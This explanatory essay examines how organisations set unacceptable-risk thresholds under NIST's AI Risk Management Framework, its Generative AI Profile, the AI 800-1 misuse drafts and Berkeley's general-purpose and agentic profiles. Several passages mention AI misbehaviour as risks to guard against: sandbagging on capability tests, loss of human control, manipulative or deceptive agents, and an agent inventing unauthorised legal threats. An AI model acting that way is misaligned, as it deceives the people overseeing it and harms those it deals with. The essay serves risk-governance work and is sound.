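# Unacceptable-risk thresholds in AI risk profiles based on the NIST framework

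## What the NIST framework leaves its users to decide

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any sector. Most of it describes how to find, measure and respond to the risks of an AI system, but it also advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system whose risk is unacceptable.

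The framework gives no figure or test for deciding when a risk is "unacceptable". An organisation that wants to follow the advice has to set its own unacceptable-risk threshold, beyond which development or deployment stops or does not begin. Profiles adapt the framework to a particular technology, sector or use, and some of them explicitly call for such a threshold.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so an unlikely disaster and a near-certain nuisance can amount to the same risk. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. People disagree about who should set that tolerance because the harm may fall on individuals, society or the planet rather than on the organisation.

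### Functions, subcategories and profiles

The framework's core has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Under Map, the organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might hurt. Under Measure, it tests and analyses the risks identified under Map, and under Manage it ranks those risks and acts on them. Each function has categories, which are split into numbered subcategories, 72 in all. NIST words each subcategory as an outcome the organisation has already achieved. Users may choose among the subcategories and take them in almost any order, though NIST expects most to begin with Govern and go on to Map.

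Only five of the framework's 72 subcategories mention risk tolerance, and only one, MAP 1.5, calls for the organisation to set it. Its full text is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It doesn't specify a unit, a method or who decides. GOVERN 2.3 comes closest to naming a decision-maker, because it makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. A company could satisfy MAP 1.5 by documenting that it accepts moderate risk.

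The other four subcategories put the tolerance to use once it exists:

- GOVERN 1.3 matches effort to tolerance: the organisation has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, given how much risk it will bear.
- MAP 3.2 links the expected costs of a system's errors to the tolerance.
- MEASURE 1.3 lets the tolerance decide how far the organisation consults outside experts and affected communities.
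- MEASURE 2.6 is the strictest. Before deployment the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that its residual risk, meaning the risk left after treatment, does not exceed the tolerance.

Any vagueness in the tolerance documented under MAP 1.5 carries over to every subcategory that relies on it. If the documented tolerance is "moderate", almost any test result can pass MEASURE 2.6. GOVERN 1.3 also depends on a tolerance that the organisation does not determine until MAP 1.5. NIST expects users to repeat the functions and cross-refer between them, which solves this in principle, but in practice somebody has to draft a provisional tolerance before the first pass.

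Organisations decide whether to proceed at two points. NIST expects them to know enough by the end of mapping, before they have measured anything, to make an initial go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. The fuller decision comes later, in MANAGE 1.1, which covers whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. MANAGE 1.1 does not mention tolerance. It also lacks a rule such as "proceed only if MEASURE 2.6 is satisfied", which users have to add themselves.

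MANAGE 2.4, which covers the means of switching a system off, has a similar gap. It applies to systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, so its wording does not cover a system that works as intended but is still too dangerous.

NIST describes three kinds of profile but prescribes no template for any of them. A use-case profile implements the framework for a specific setting, "based on the requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". NIST's examples are profiles for hiring and fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers something that many sectors share, such as large language models. A temporal profile describes the current state of an organisation's risk management or the state it wants to reach, and comparing the two shows what it still has to do.

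The definition of a use-case profile includes risk tolerance, so a lender that writes a profile for its own credit model records its own tolerance. People drafting a profile for systems they will never run have no such tolerance to record. NIST draws roughly this contrast in workshop slides, where a bank's face recognition for new customers is a "use case", while criminal justice, financial lending and large language models each get a "profile" for the whole field. The drafters of a field-wide profile can leave the tolerance unspecified, as the framework does, or set one for everyone who uses the profile.

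The framework leaves room for risk boundaries that apply across a field. NIST lists trade associations, standards bodies, researchers and advocacy groups among those who may supply norms for AI risk and "designate boundaries for AI operation". NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 and the profiles from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, are field-wide.

### Why NIST declines to set a tolerance

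In less than a page on risk tolerance, NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and gives several reasons. Acceptable risk depends heavily on the application. The policies and norms of owners, industries, communities and lawmakers also influence it, and these change over time. Organisations differ in their priorities and resources, and the methods for weighing harms against benefits are still under debate.

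The argument from context is the strongest of these. A program that recommends drug doses should be held to a stricter limit than one that recommends films, even if both make mistakes equally often. The argument from organisational differences is weaker because it explains why firms have different tolerances without showing that they ought to. A start-up may be more willing than a hospital to take a risk, but that doesn't lessen the harm to anyone its product injures.

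The argument that thresholds should depend on context is somewhat weaker for the largest harms, since a pandemic is equally bad whichever company's model helped to cause it. Context still affects likelihood, which depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place. So there is a fair case that all organizations could use the same severity limits for catastrophic harm, though each would still have to estimate the probabilities itself.

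Under the NIST framework, organisations should first follow any rules on risk criteria and tolerance that already exist in their law, sector or profession. Where there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST does not explain what counts as reasonable. A bank or a hospital has a good deal of existing guidance to follow, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one usable for many tasks, such as a large language model) has much less, because its product belongs to no single sector.

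An organisation also cannot simply set its risk tolerance at zero. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes scarce resources.

The NIST framework starts to work only after somebody has defined how much risk is tolerable. NIST acknowledges that, to the extent that the difficulties of specifying tolerance remain unresolved, there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily ...". By this account, the framework may not work at all where people cannot agree how much risk is too much.

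### The passage on ceasing

In a section on prioritising risks (p. 8), NIST writes that where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". It gives three triggers: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. NIST introduces these with "such as", so they are examples and an organisation may add others.

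The framework's advice is clear enough, but its users would need to define nearly every important word in it more fully before they could use it to act on test results.

| Words in the passage | What they leave open | What an organisation would have to write down |
|---|---|---|
| "significant negative impacts are imminent" | How large an impact, and whether "imminent" means hours or months | A size of harm and a time horizon |
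| "severe harms are actually occurring" | One death or a thousand; how far the system must be the cause | A severity scale and a rule for attributing harm |
| "catastrophic risks are present" | How bad a catastrophe is, and how likely it must be to count as present | A severity floor and a probability |
| "cease in a safe manner" | Whether to pause training, withdraw the product or both, and how fast | Actions, deadlines and the person who gives the order |
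| "sufficiently managed" | The point at which work may start again | A test for restarting |

The trigger for severe harms needs the least preparation because people can see the harm, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. The trigger for imminent impacts gives some warning. Only the trigger for catastrophic risks can stop a system well before anything has gone wrong, and it depends on a number more than the other two do.

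The reason lies in NIST's definition of risk. If risk combines likelihood and severity, then a catastrophic risk is present whenever the likelihood of catastrophe is above zero, and the passage would halt a great many capable systems over a one-in-a-billion chance. But no developer has to concede that a remote possibility counts as "present", so a looser reading would halt none. For example, if a team estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 5,000 people, two careful readers could disagree about whether a catastrophic risk is present.

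A single figure for expected harm would not be enough to set the threshold either. In the team's example, the expected toll is half a death a year (5,000 divided by 10,000). A hospital triage tool that reliably kills one patient every two years has the same expected toll. Yet the hospital tool falls under severe harms occurring and the model under catastrophic risks, and most people would judge them differently. A usable threshold probably needs a separate probability for each band of severity.

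Under the NIST framework, the possibility of death does not seem to make a risk unacceptable on its own. In its discussion of safety, NIST writes that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent prioritisation and the most thorough risk management, but it does not call for a halt. NIST leaves each organisation to decide when such a risk is serious enough to require stopping.

### Two kinds of threshold

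A risk threshold is set in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. A town uses one if it closes a bridge once engineers put the yearly chance of collapse above one in 10,000. A capability threshold is set in terms of what a thing can do, as a stand-in for risk. For example, many countries treat an electric bicycle as a moped once its motor can push it past a set speed. An inspector measures that speed on a test bench, and nobody estimates the chance that a particular rider will hit somebody.

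For an AI model, a risk threshold might be a maximum yearly probability that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The passage on page 8 is about risk levels, so a risk threshold fits it directly. A capability threshold needs a further argument that a model with this ability, given its likely users and actual safeguards, poses an unacceptable risk.

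NIST's account of why AI risk is hard to measure explains much of the appeal of testing whether a model can perform a task instead of measuring its risk directly. There is no consensus on robust and verifiable methods for measuring risk. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in the real world, and measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones. The inner workings of many systems are opaque, and the firm that deploys a model may not know how the developer measured its risk.

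However, NIST also warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements, and this applies to capability tests at least as much as to estimates of risk. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low, so a model that has not been tested cannot be counted as having passed. NIST says people should use their judgement to set precise threshold values for its trustworthiness metrics, and it gives no further guidance on those values.

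### Where the revision stands

NIST is revising the framework, but no new text, draft or final, appears to have come out by November 2026. NIST's main web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" in June 2026. In August, the online edition of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) in the agency's resource centre still described a revised version as in progress. Anyone writing a threshold in December 2026 therefore still works from the January 2023 text.

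The known instructions for revising the framework do not address risk tolerance. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST may change more than that. It originally planned a formal review with outside input no later than 2028. Because NIST reserves changes to the first digit of the version number for major revisions, the new number will be an early indication of how much has changed.

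The terminology is also changing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. By 30 September 2026, NIST had retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed the framework under its old name.

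New profiles are still being prepared from the framework's old text. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST plans to update the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions for each subcategory (including MAP 1.5), only after it revises the framework.

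## What the profiles tell an organisation to do

NIST has published a profile for generative AI and drafted guidelines on the misuse of powerful AI models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a profile for general-purpose AI models. All three are relevant to deciding how much risk is too much, but none gives a figure. They differ in how directly they recommend that an organisation set a threshold, which risks it should count, and what it should do when a model exceeds it.

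NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) shares its main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, with the framework itself. It covers twelve risks of AI that produces text, images or other content, from easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to copyright infringement. For some of the framework's subcategories, the profile suggests actions to reduce these risks, and each organisation works out which actions apply to it.

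The profile suggests no actions for MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance, or MANAGE 1.1, on whether to proceed. It reflects the priorities of the public working group that worked with NIST, which concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST may add the missing subcategories later, and until then it refers users to the framework and the Playbook. Most of the profile's advice on thresholds is under GOVERN 1.3, which covers how much risk management an organisation needs.

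The misuse guidelines, AI 800-1, are a companion to the framework, not a profile of it. They are for developers of dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a weapon. NIST issued two drafts of the guidelines, titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and January 2025.

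NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* set 15 March 2025 as the deadline for public comments on the later draft of AI 800-1. As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, listed no later step on its page *updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*. A developer that cites AI 800-1 is therefore probably citing a draft.

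The Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is mainly for the companies that build the largest models. It is version 1.1, following a first version from 2023 and earlier guidance by Barrett and others from 2022. It gives advice on both MAP 1.5 and MANAGE 1.1 and includes both in its short list of minimum steps for anyone using the profile.

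### Asking for a threshold

NIST suggests seven actions under GOVERN 1.3 in the Generative AI Profile. Two of them are about sorting systems into risk tiers and keeping a ranking of risks up to date. In the other five, the organisation:

- sets minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and reviews them as part of its go/no-go procedure
- writes a test plan and a response policy, before it develops highly capable models, for CBRN and cyberattack capabilities
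- asks the communities with a stake in a system which uses are unacceptable
- re-evaluates its risk tolerance to account for unacceptable risks
- plans how it would halt development or deployment of a system whose risk is unacceptable.

The minimum thresholds in the first of these actions are standards that a system has to reach. They could easily be mistaken for unacceptable-risk thresholds, which are lines that a system must not cross. For example, a company might launch a customer service chatbot only if it answers 97% of test questions correctly. That is a good go/no-go threshold, but the company could apply it without asking what harm the other 3% of answers might do. NIST adds that approval thresholds should reflect measurements of a system's capabilities and risks, so a company could set a limit on dangerous capabilities under this action, but it could also follow the action without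 setting one.

The risk tiers have a similar weakness. NIST lists nine factors to consider when defining them, including harm to public safety, possible malicious use, psychological effects on people and unreliable decisions, but doesn't explain how to combine them. Two firms could both follow this advice and still put the same chatbot in different tiers.

In the action on re-evaluating tolerance, NIST repeats two of the framework's three examples of unacceptable risk and rewords the other, changing "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is broader because a harm can be large-scale without being catastrophic (a chatbot might give a million people slightly wrong tax advice), and because something that could occur does not have to be present yet. Read literally, it would cover almost any chatbot with many users.

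However, the consequence of meeting the description is milder in the profile. Under the framework, development and deployment should cease, whereas under the profile the organisation should reconsider its tolerance and may decide to keep it. The team with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack would have to accept that a large-scale risk "could occur", but would then only have to review its tolerance. The change probably makes reviews more likely, but not halts.

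NIST came closest to demanding a threshold in the 2024 draft of the misuse guidelines. Practice 2.1 of that draft was "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable." The developer would reach that level in several steps:

1. It lists threat profiles, each of which combines a type of attacker, a capability of the model and a malicious task.
2. For each profile, it assesses how much harm a successful attack would do and how much the model would help compared with the attacker's other tools.
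3. It estimates how often attackers might try.
4. It defines a risk threshold for each profile, weighing the model's potential benefits against the risk of misuse.
5. It documents the thresholds and keeps refining them as circumstances change.

A separate threshold for each threat profile is an advantage. A developer might tolerate a fairly high chance that criminals use its model to write phishing emails but only a tiny chance that a terrorist group uses it to make a pathogen. A single limit for "misuse" would be too strict for phishing or too lax for pathogens.

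Step 4 is open to abuse. NIST gives an increase in expected benefits as an example of a reason to refine a threshold, but doesn't specify who must benefit. A company could raise its risk tolerance as its model became more profitable and still be following the draft. Accepting more risk for more benefit isn't wrong in itself, and people do it when they choose surgery. But surgical patients take the risk for their own benefit, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model.

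By January 2025, NIST had dropped the instruction to identify an unacceptable level of risk. Under Practice 2.1 of the 2025 draft, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, chooses safeguards for each worrying capability and collects evidence that they are adequate. The developer should still take risk tolerance into account and, when it deploys the model, should be able to document that the risks "were within the organization's risk tolerances". It needs a tolerance to complete this record, although the draft no longer has a practice telling it to write one.

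There is a reasonable case for the change. NIST's 2024 draft listed the unclear relationship between a measured capability and the risk of harm as one of the main difficulties in the field. Developers can test capabilities, so matching safeguards to them avoids the harder task of estimating risk at the planning stage.

But the developer has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the developer cannot tell whether that is enough without some idea of how many such requests to expect, how much damage the remaining 1% could do and how much damage it is prepared to risk. Under the 2025 draft the developer can put off that question, but must still answer it before release.

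Under MAP 1.5, Barrett and colleagues ask developers of general-purpose models to set policies on "unacceptable-risk thresholds" for both development and deployment. At a minimum, these policies should prevent risks with a "substantial probability" of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer has not adequately mitigated. The threshold can be quantitative, qualitative or a mixture of the two.

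Under the policy, a developer would have to define how probable an outcome is, how bad it is and how well the safeguards work. The policy improves on the framework's passage on ceasing because its requirement of "substantial probability" rules out halting over remote possibilities.

The phrase may also allow some risks that most people would want to stop. Barrett and colleagues use it for significant, severe and catastrophic outcomes alike. Few people would call 1 in 10,000 a substantial probability, so the team with the dangerous model could conclude that it was within the policy. A developer who adopts the wording would do well to define "substantial" separately for each level of severity.

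In a footnote, Barrett and colleagues quote a stricter rule from a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and others. Under that rule, a developer should not deploy a frontier model that poses severe risks to public safety or global security unless the developer can mitigate them with sufficiently high confidence. The rule in the main text and the one in the footnote can lead to different decisions when nobody knows how well the safeguards work. A developer following the main text could say that it had no evidence of a substantial probability of harm, and proceed. Under the footnote's rule, it should not deploy, because it would lack sufficient confidence in its mitigation. Companies adopting MAP 1.5 should choose between these rules deliberately, since uncertainty about safeguards is common. In the 2025 draft, NIST calls safeguards against misuse "often brittle" and the methods for evaluating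 them "nascent".

Barrett and colleagues also tested the draft guidance for version 1.1 on existing foundation models and published the test separately. A retrospective test checks whether people can apply the guidance to real models, but it cannot show whether a threshold would have led a developer to hold a model back, because the developer had already made that decision.

### Who decides the level

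In all three documents, the organisation sets its own level. The Generative AI Profile gives outsiders a small role, as stakeholder communities help to identify unacceptable uses but don't set the level. A patients' group might persuade a health company that its chatbot should never diagnose cancer, but the group would have no say in how often the chatbot may give harmful advice on anything else.

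An organisation that buys in a model has to apply its own risk tolerance to it. NIST's actions on third parties include this, for both models and datasets, along with reassessing the risk after fine-tuning (further training on new data). A hospital therefore can't rely only on a developer's decision that a model is safe enough to release, although the hospital will usually know much less than the developer about how the model behaves.

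Throughout their profile, Barrett and colleagues deal with this difference in knowledge by applying the principle that an organisation should take on the risk assessment tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The developer would therefore test for dangerous capabilities, since it has the fullest access to the model, and the hospital would assess how a wrong answer could harm its patients.

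Under the profiles, a threshold should reflect the organisation's risk tolerance and also "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to users, affected communities, society and the planet. Critics can appeal to those notions when they challenge a developer's choice of threshold. A company whose threshold allowed a 5% chance of a mass poisoning could not defend it simply by saying that its board was comfortable with the risk.

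It is hard to find out what the broadly recognised notions are. Barrett and colleagues cite the framework's passage on ceasing, the Generative AI Profile's version of it, and a code of conduct from the G7 countries' Hiroshima Process. Under the G7 code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists or criminals, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. These texts are good evidence that governments agree on the kinds of harm to avoid, but they contain no agreed level of probability, and "substantial" is again undefined. A separate paper by Berkeley researchers covers intolerable risk in more detail.

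NIST's Playbook offers more practical advice, which Barrett and colleagues single out as especially useful for general-purpose models. It advises organisations to identify a "maximum allowable risk tolerance", above which they will not deploy a system or will retire it early. The organisation should also be able to explain how it arrived at the maximum and what assumptions it made. An honest explanation would be very useful to an outsider, even if the maximum turned out to be too high.

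A developer can also set a limit by prohibiting certain uses. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to write policies on unacceptable categories of use, based partly on the high-stakes misuse they have identified, and to tell the relevant people which uses are disallowed. Prohibitions are the easiest limits to write because they require no estimate of probability, but they are also the easiest to break. A rule against using a model for cyberattacks, for example, does little to stop somebody who is already planning a crime. Prohibitions are therefore useful alongside an unacceptable-risk threshold but are a poor replacement for one.

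### Which risks count towards the threshold

NIST limited the Generative AI Profile to risks that already had empirical evidence when it wrote the profile in 2024. It left out speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems, though it may add more risks in future updates. Loss of human control over an AI system is not one of the twelve risks listed. An organisation that took its list of risks from the profile could work through it all without considering whether to set a threshold for loss of control.

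The limit makes sense for a document that suggests concrete actions, because it is hard to give useful advice on measuring a risk that nobody has observed. It is less suitable for setting thresholds, because a threshold has to be in place before the harm occurs, and good evidence of a severe harm may come only after it has happened.

Such evidence can quickly go out of date, as NIST's account of CBRN weapons shows. The profile cites research which found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provides, and adds that making and using a weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure. The research covered the models of the time, and NIST recommends continued assessment. An organisation that used the finding to justify a relaxed threshold would need to repeat the assessment for each more capable model.

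Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to track important risks that nobody can measure yet. Their list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm includes the loss of understanding and control of an AI system. They also added material on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, to version 1.1. Capability thresholds depend on test results, so a model that sandbags might pass despite having the capability that the threshold was meant to catch.

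Unlike either profile, AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse and excludes accidents, however severe. The 2025 draft also covers only marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. When assessing this risk, a developer should account for the tools attackers already have, including other AI models.

The choice of baseline can greatly affect the answer. Suppose attackers with today's tools have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a certain kind of attack, and a new model would add 1 in 50,000 to that. The developer may consider this increase small enough to accept. If five developers in a row release models that each add the same amount, the total chance doubles to 2 in 10,000, but each developer measures an increase of only 1 in 50,000 because the earlier releases are part of its baseline.

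The argument for setting thresholds on marginal risk is still strong. If attackers can already get the same help from a textbook or a rival's model, holding back a new model gives up its benefits and prevents very little harm. But a developer that sets only a marginal threshold cannot tell when the total risk has become intolerable. It could fix this by recording the baseline it used and setting a second limit on the total risk.

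### The example for AI agents

The most specific threshold in MAP 1.5 is an example for AI agents, which are systems that take actions rather than only answering questions. Barrett and colleagues suggest a policy of not developing or deploying an agent if all of the following are true:

- The agent is capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation or deception.
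- There is a substantial chance that it will not correctly follow human intentions.
- The developer cannot currently prevent or detect this adequately.

Barrett and colleagues give two reasons an agent might fail to follow human intentions. The designers may have specified the wrong objective. An example elsewhere in the profile is a social media algorithm designed to keep users engaged that ends up showing them extremist content. Or the system may have learned a goal that fits its training examples but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations, which researchers call goal mis-generalisation.

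This example combines the two kinds of threshold. The condition on harm is a capability threshold, which the developer can test for. The condition on human intentions is closer to a risk threshold, because it involves a probability. Since the risk is unacceptable only if all the conditions hold, a highly persuasive agent could be acceptable if the developer had good evidence that it followed instructions reliably, as could an unreliable agent that was too weak to hurt anyone.

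An agent that negotiates debt repayments with customers might be very persuasive in tests and, in 2% of conversations, invent legal threats that its developer never authorised. The developer would have to decide whether 2% is a substantial chance and whether its monitoring is good enough. If the monitoring catches invented threats only after the customer has read them, the developer has detected the behaviour without preventing it. Barrett and colleagues' phrase "cannot be adequately prevented or detected" doesn't make clear whether detection alone would be enough. It may well be for harms that are easy to reverse, but a developer should require prevention for irreversible ones.

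The example threshold also would not cover an agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions, because that agent is following human intentions. For that case, the developer would have to rely on its general policy on severe outcomes or its list of prohibited uses.

Barrett and colleagues had listed agentic AI as an issue for future versions, and in February 2026 Madkour, Newman and four co-authors published a separate 67-page Berkeley profile for agents, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), it covers systems that act with increasing autonomy, and Madkour and colleagues think model-centred approaches are inadequate for these systems. A developer of agents should therefore treat the MAP 1.5 example as a starting point.

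### Leaving a margin of safety

NIST recommends a margin of safety, and so do Barrett and colleagues, but they mean different things by it. For Barrett and colleagues, it is a buffer between the worst plausible failures of a system and the unacceptable-risk threshold. They recommend considering one for models that may have unknown emergent properties, especially frontier models (the most advanced ones), and point out that safety engineers in other fields do something similar. In NIST's 2025 draft of AI 800-1, the margin is a buffer between the risk a developer estimates before deployment and the actual risk once people are using the model. It allows for attackers learning new ways to misuse the model and get around its safeguards.

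A developer could reach opposite decisions depending on which of these it used. Suppose its threshold for a mass-casualty attack is a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. Its best estimate for the new model is 1 in 50,000, and its most pessimistic plausible estimate is 1 in 8,000. The developer also thinks attackers' ingenuity could triple the best estimate after release.

| Method | Figure compared with the threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Decision |
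|---|---|---|
| No margin | 1 in 50,000 | Go |
| Margin for attackers' learning, as in the 2025 draft of AI 800-1 | About 1 in 17,000 | Go |
| Margin below the threshold for the worst plausible case, as in the Berkeley profile | 1 in 8,000 | No-go |

The Berkeley margin is more cautious because it starts from the worst plausible case. But somebody has to decide how bad a case can be before it stops being plausible, and a developer who wanted to release the model could make the estimate less pessimistic. NIST's margin is harder to argue away, since attackers certainly do learn, but it protects against only one kind of error. Neither document specifies the size of the margin. NIST advises a larger one where risks are more severe or less certain, which is a good reason to set it separately for each threat profile.

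### When to halt

Under the Generative AI Profile, an organisation plans how it would halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST doesn't list what the plan should contain, but some of the profile's other actions could supply the details. Under these, the organisation has protocols for deactivating systems when necessary. It sets specific criteria for deactivation in line with its risk tolerance and reviews them regularly. When a system meets the criteria, staff escalate it to the organisation's risk management authority. The organisation also has a communication plan that covers the reasons for the shutdown, the removal of users' access and the alternatives available to them.

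These deactivation criteria partly fill the gap in MANAGE 2.4. Because NIST now ties them to risk tolerance, an organisation can write a criterion for deactivating a system that works as intended but is too dangerous, though the organisation still has to set that tolerance itself.

NIST is less firm about what should happen when a risk exceeds the tolerance. MANAGE 1.3 lists four responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The Generative AI Profile sensibly removes acceptance for risks beyond the tolerance, but it keeps transfer. A company can transfer a financial risk by buying insurance, but if its model might help somebody to spread a disease, insurance would protect the company's shareholders and not the people who fall ill. An organisation that is serious about harm to the public should also rule out transfer in its own policy.

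The clearest instruction to halt in the 2025 draft of AI 800-1 concerns theft of a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Some models are safe only while outsiders cannot copy their weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The draft says a developer should build such a model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. If the developer learns that this risk has increased, it should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control. This trigger is concrete enough to act on because a security team can report a breach or a new vulnerability.

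The advice on releasing a model is softer. If a developer cannot adequately manage the risk with safeguards, it should decide whether to modify or delay the deployment. It might add safeguards, spend more time on its estimates or release the model to fewer people. NIST doesn't mention cancelling the release at this point. One entry in an appendix of example mitigations is headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the text beside it says only that significant changes to the development plan may be appropriate, "including, if necessary, delaying the development of the model".

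Delay makes most sense when the developer expects better safeguards to arrive. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, delay amounts to cancellation or, more likely, leads to pressure to release the model anyway after some time has passed. NIST identifies open models as a case in which waiting is particularly valuable, because a developer has very limited means of rolling back a release once the weights are widely available. The developer of an open model therefore has to make decisions about an unacceptable-risk threshold before release, since halting deployment afterwards would achieve almost nothing.

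Barrett and colleagues repeat the framework's advice to stop when risk is unacceptable. Their main addition is to tie the threshold to the decision about whether to proceed. Under MANAGE 1.1 in the Berkeley profile, a developer checks or updates all high-priority steps, including setting thresholds under MAP 1.5, and incorporates them into every go/no-go decision, especially decisions about major stages of development and major investments. The developer should therefore consult its threshold before it pays for a large training run and again before it releases the model.

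It is still not a rule. A developer could find that its model exceeds its threshold, give weight to other considerations, go ahead, and still claim to have incorporated the step. As with the framework, the developer has to add a binding rule itself and should name the person who can enforce it.

NIST's Generative AI Profile provides some support for that person. It suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their organisation poses a specific and well-substantiated risk to public safety, and involving national security professionals where a system may threaten national security. Both could help staff challenge a decision to ignore a threshold. But the requirement that the risk be well-substantiated may discourage employees who have a worrying test result and no proof, which is roughly the position many of them would be in before a release.

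### Banks as a test of sector guidance

Banks have long experience of supervised risk management but less guidance on the newest kinds of AI. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the model risk guidance that US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also reports that finance has no shared framework or language for validating the reliability of agents. Customers, boards and examiners have to depend on the bank's judgement and its description of its own system. Regulators have trouble comparing one bank's agents with another's, so they may not notice that a bank is tolerating far more risk than its competitors. An agent's risk can also change when the bank updates the underlying model, gives the agent new tools or changes its credentials. A bank that has set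 a threshold would need to recheck the agent against it after each such change.

The Financial Services AI RMF, a February 2026 adaptation of NIST's framework, has 230 controls. A bank that adopts it should look for controls that set a level of risk. A control that only requires the bank to document its tolerance would leave the bank to decide how much risk to tolerate, as MAP 1.5 does.

The table compares the instructions on thresholds in NIST's documents and the Berkeley profile for general-purpose models.

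| Document | What it asks for | Who sets the level | Figure given | What it advises on halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile, NIST, July 2024 | Minimum thresholds for go/no-go decisions; a review of risk tolerance | The organisation, with stakeholders' views on unacceptable uses | None | A halting plan and criteria for deactivation |
| AI 800-1, NIST, July 2024 draft | An unacceptable level of misuse risk, with a threshold for each threat profile | The developer, considering benefits and legal duties | None | Plans to adjust development or deployment if risk becomes unacceptable |
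| AI 800-1, NIST, January 2025 draft | Safeguards matched to capabilities, in the context of existing tolerances | The developer | None | Adjust or halt development if the risk of theft rises; modify or delay a risky deployment |
| General-purpose AI profile, Barrett and colleagues, January 2025 | Unacceptable-risk thresholds, prohibited uses and, for frontier models, a margin of safety | The developer, informed by broadly recognised notions of unacceptable risk | None | Cease until risks are manageable; check thresholds at each go/no-go decision |

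## Writing a threshold and putting a number on it

A developer that follows the Berkeley profile's advice under MAP 1.5 still has to write its own threshold. It must choose which harm the threshold covers, whether to express it as a risk or as something the model can do, what to compare the model with, what level is too high and how much margin to leave. Choosing in that order makes sense because a figure such as "1 in 10,000" means little until people know which event and period it covers.

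Suppose a hypothetical developer's next model might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. The developer's analysts estimate that about ten groups a year attempt such an attack and that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Before the model's release, the expected rate is therefore 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one per century.

### Choosing the harm

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, define intolerable risk very broadly. Their definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause may be deliberate misuse, a system failure, or a chain of events that nobody intended. They apply the definition to eight categories:

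- CBRN weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption.

Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They widened it after workshops with outside experts because they had come to think the most likely harms would build up slowly as AI spread through areas such as health care and lending.

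The wider list is fairer to the people AI is already hurting, but it makes thresholds harder to write. People can count the deaths from an attack, but they would struggle to agree on whether a change in social norms was unwelcome, let alone how likely it was.

Even a countable harm needs defined limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators set thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and shipping, and identifies several decisions to make before setting a number.

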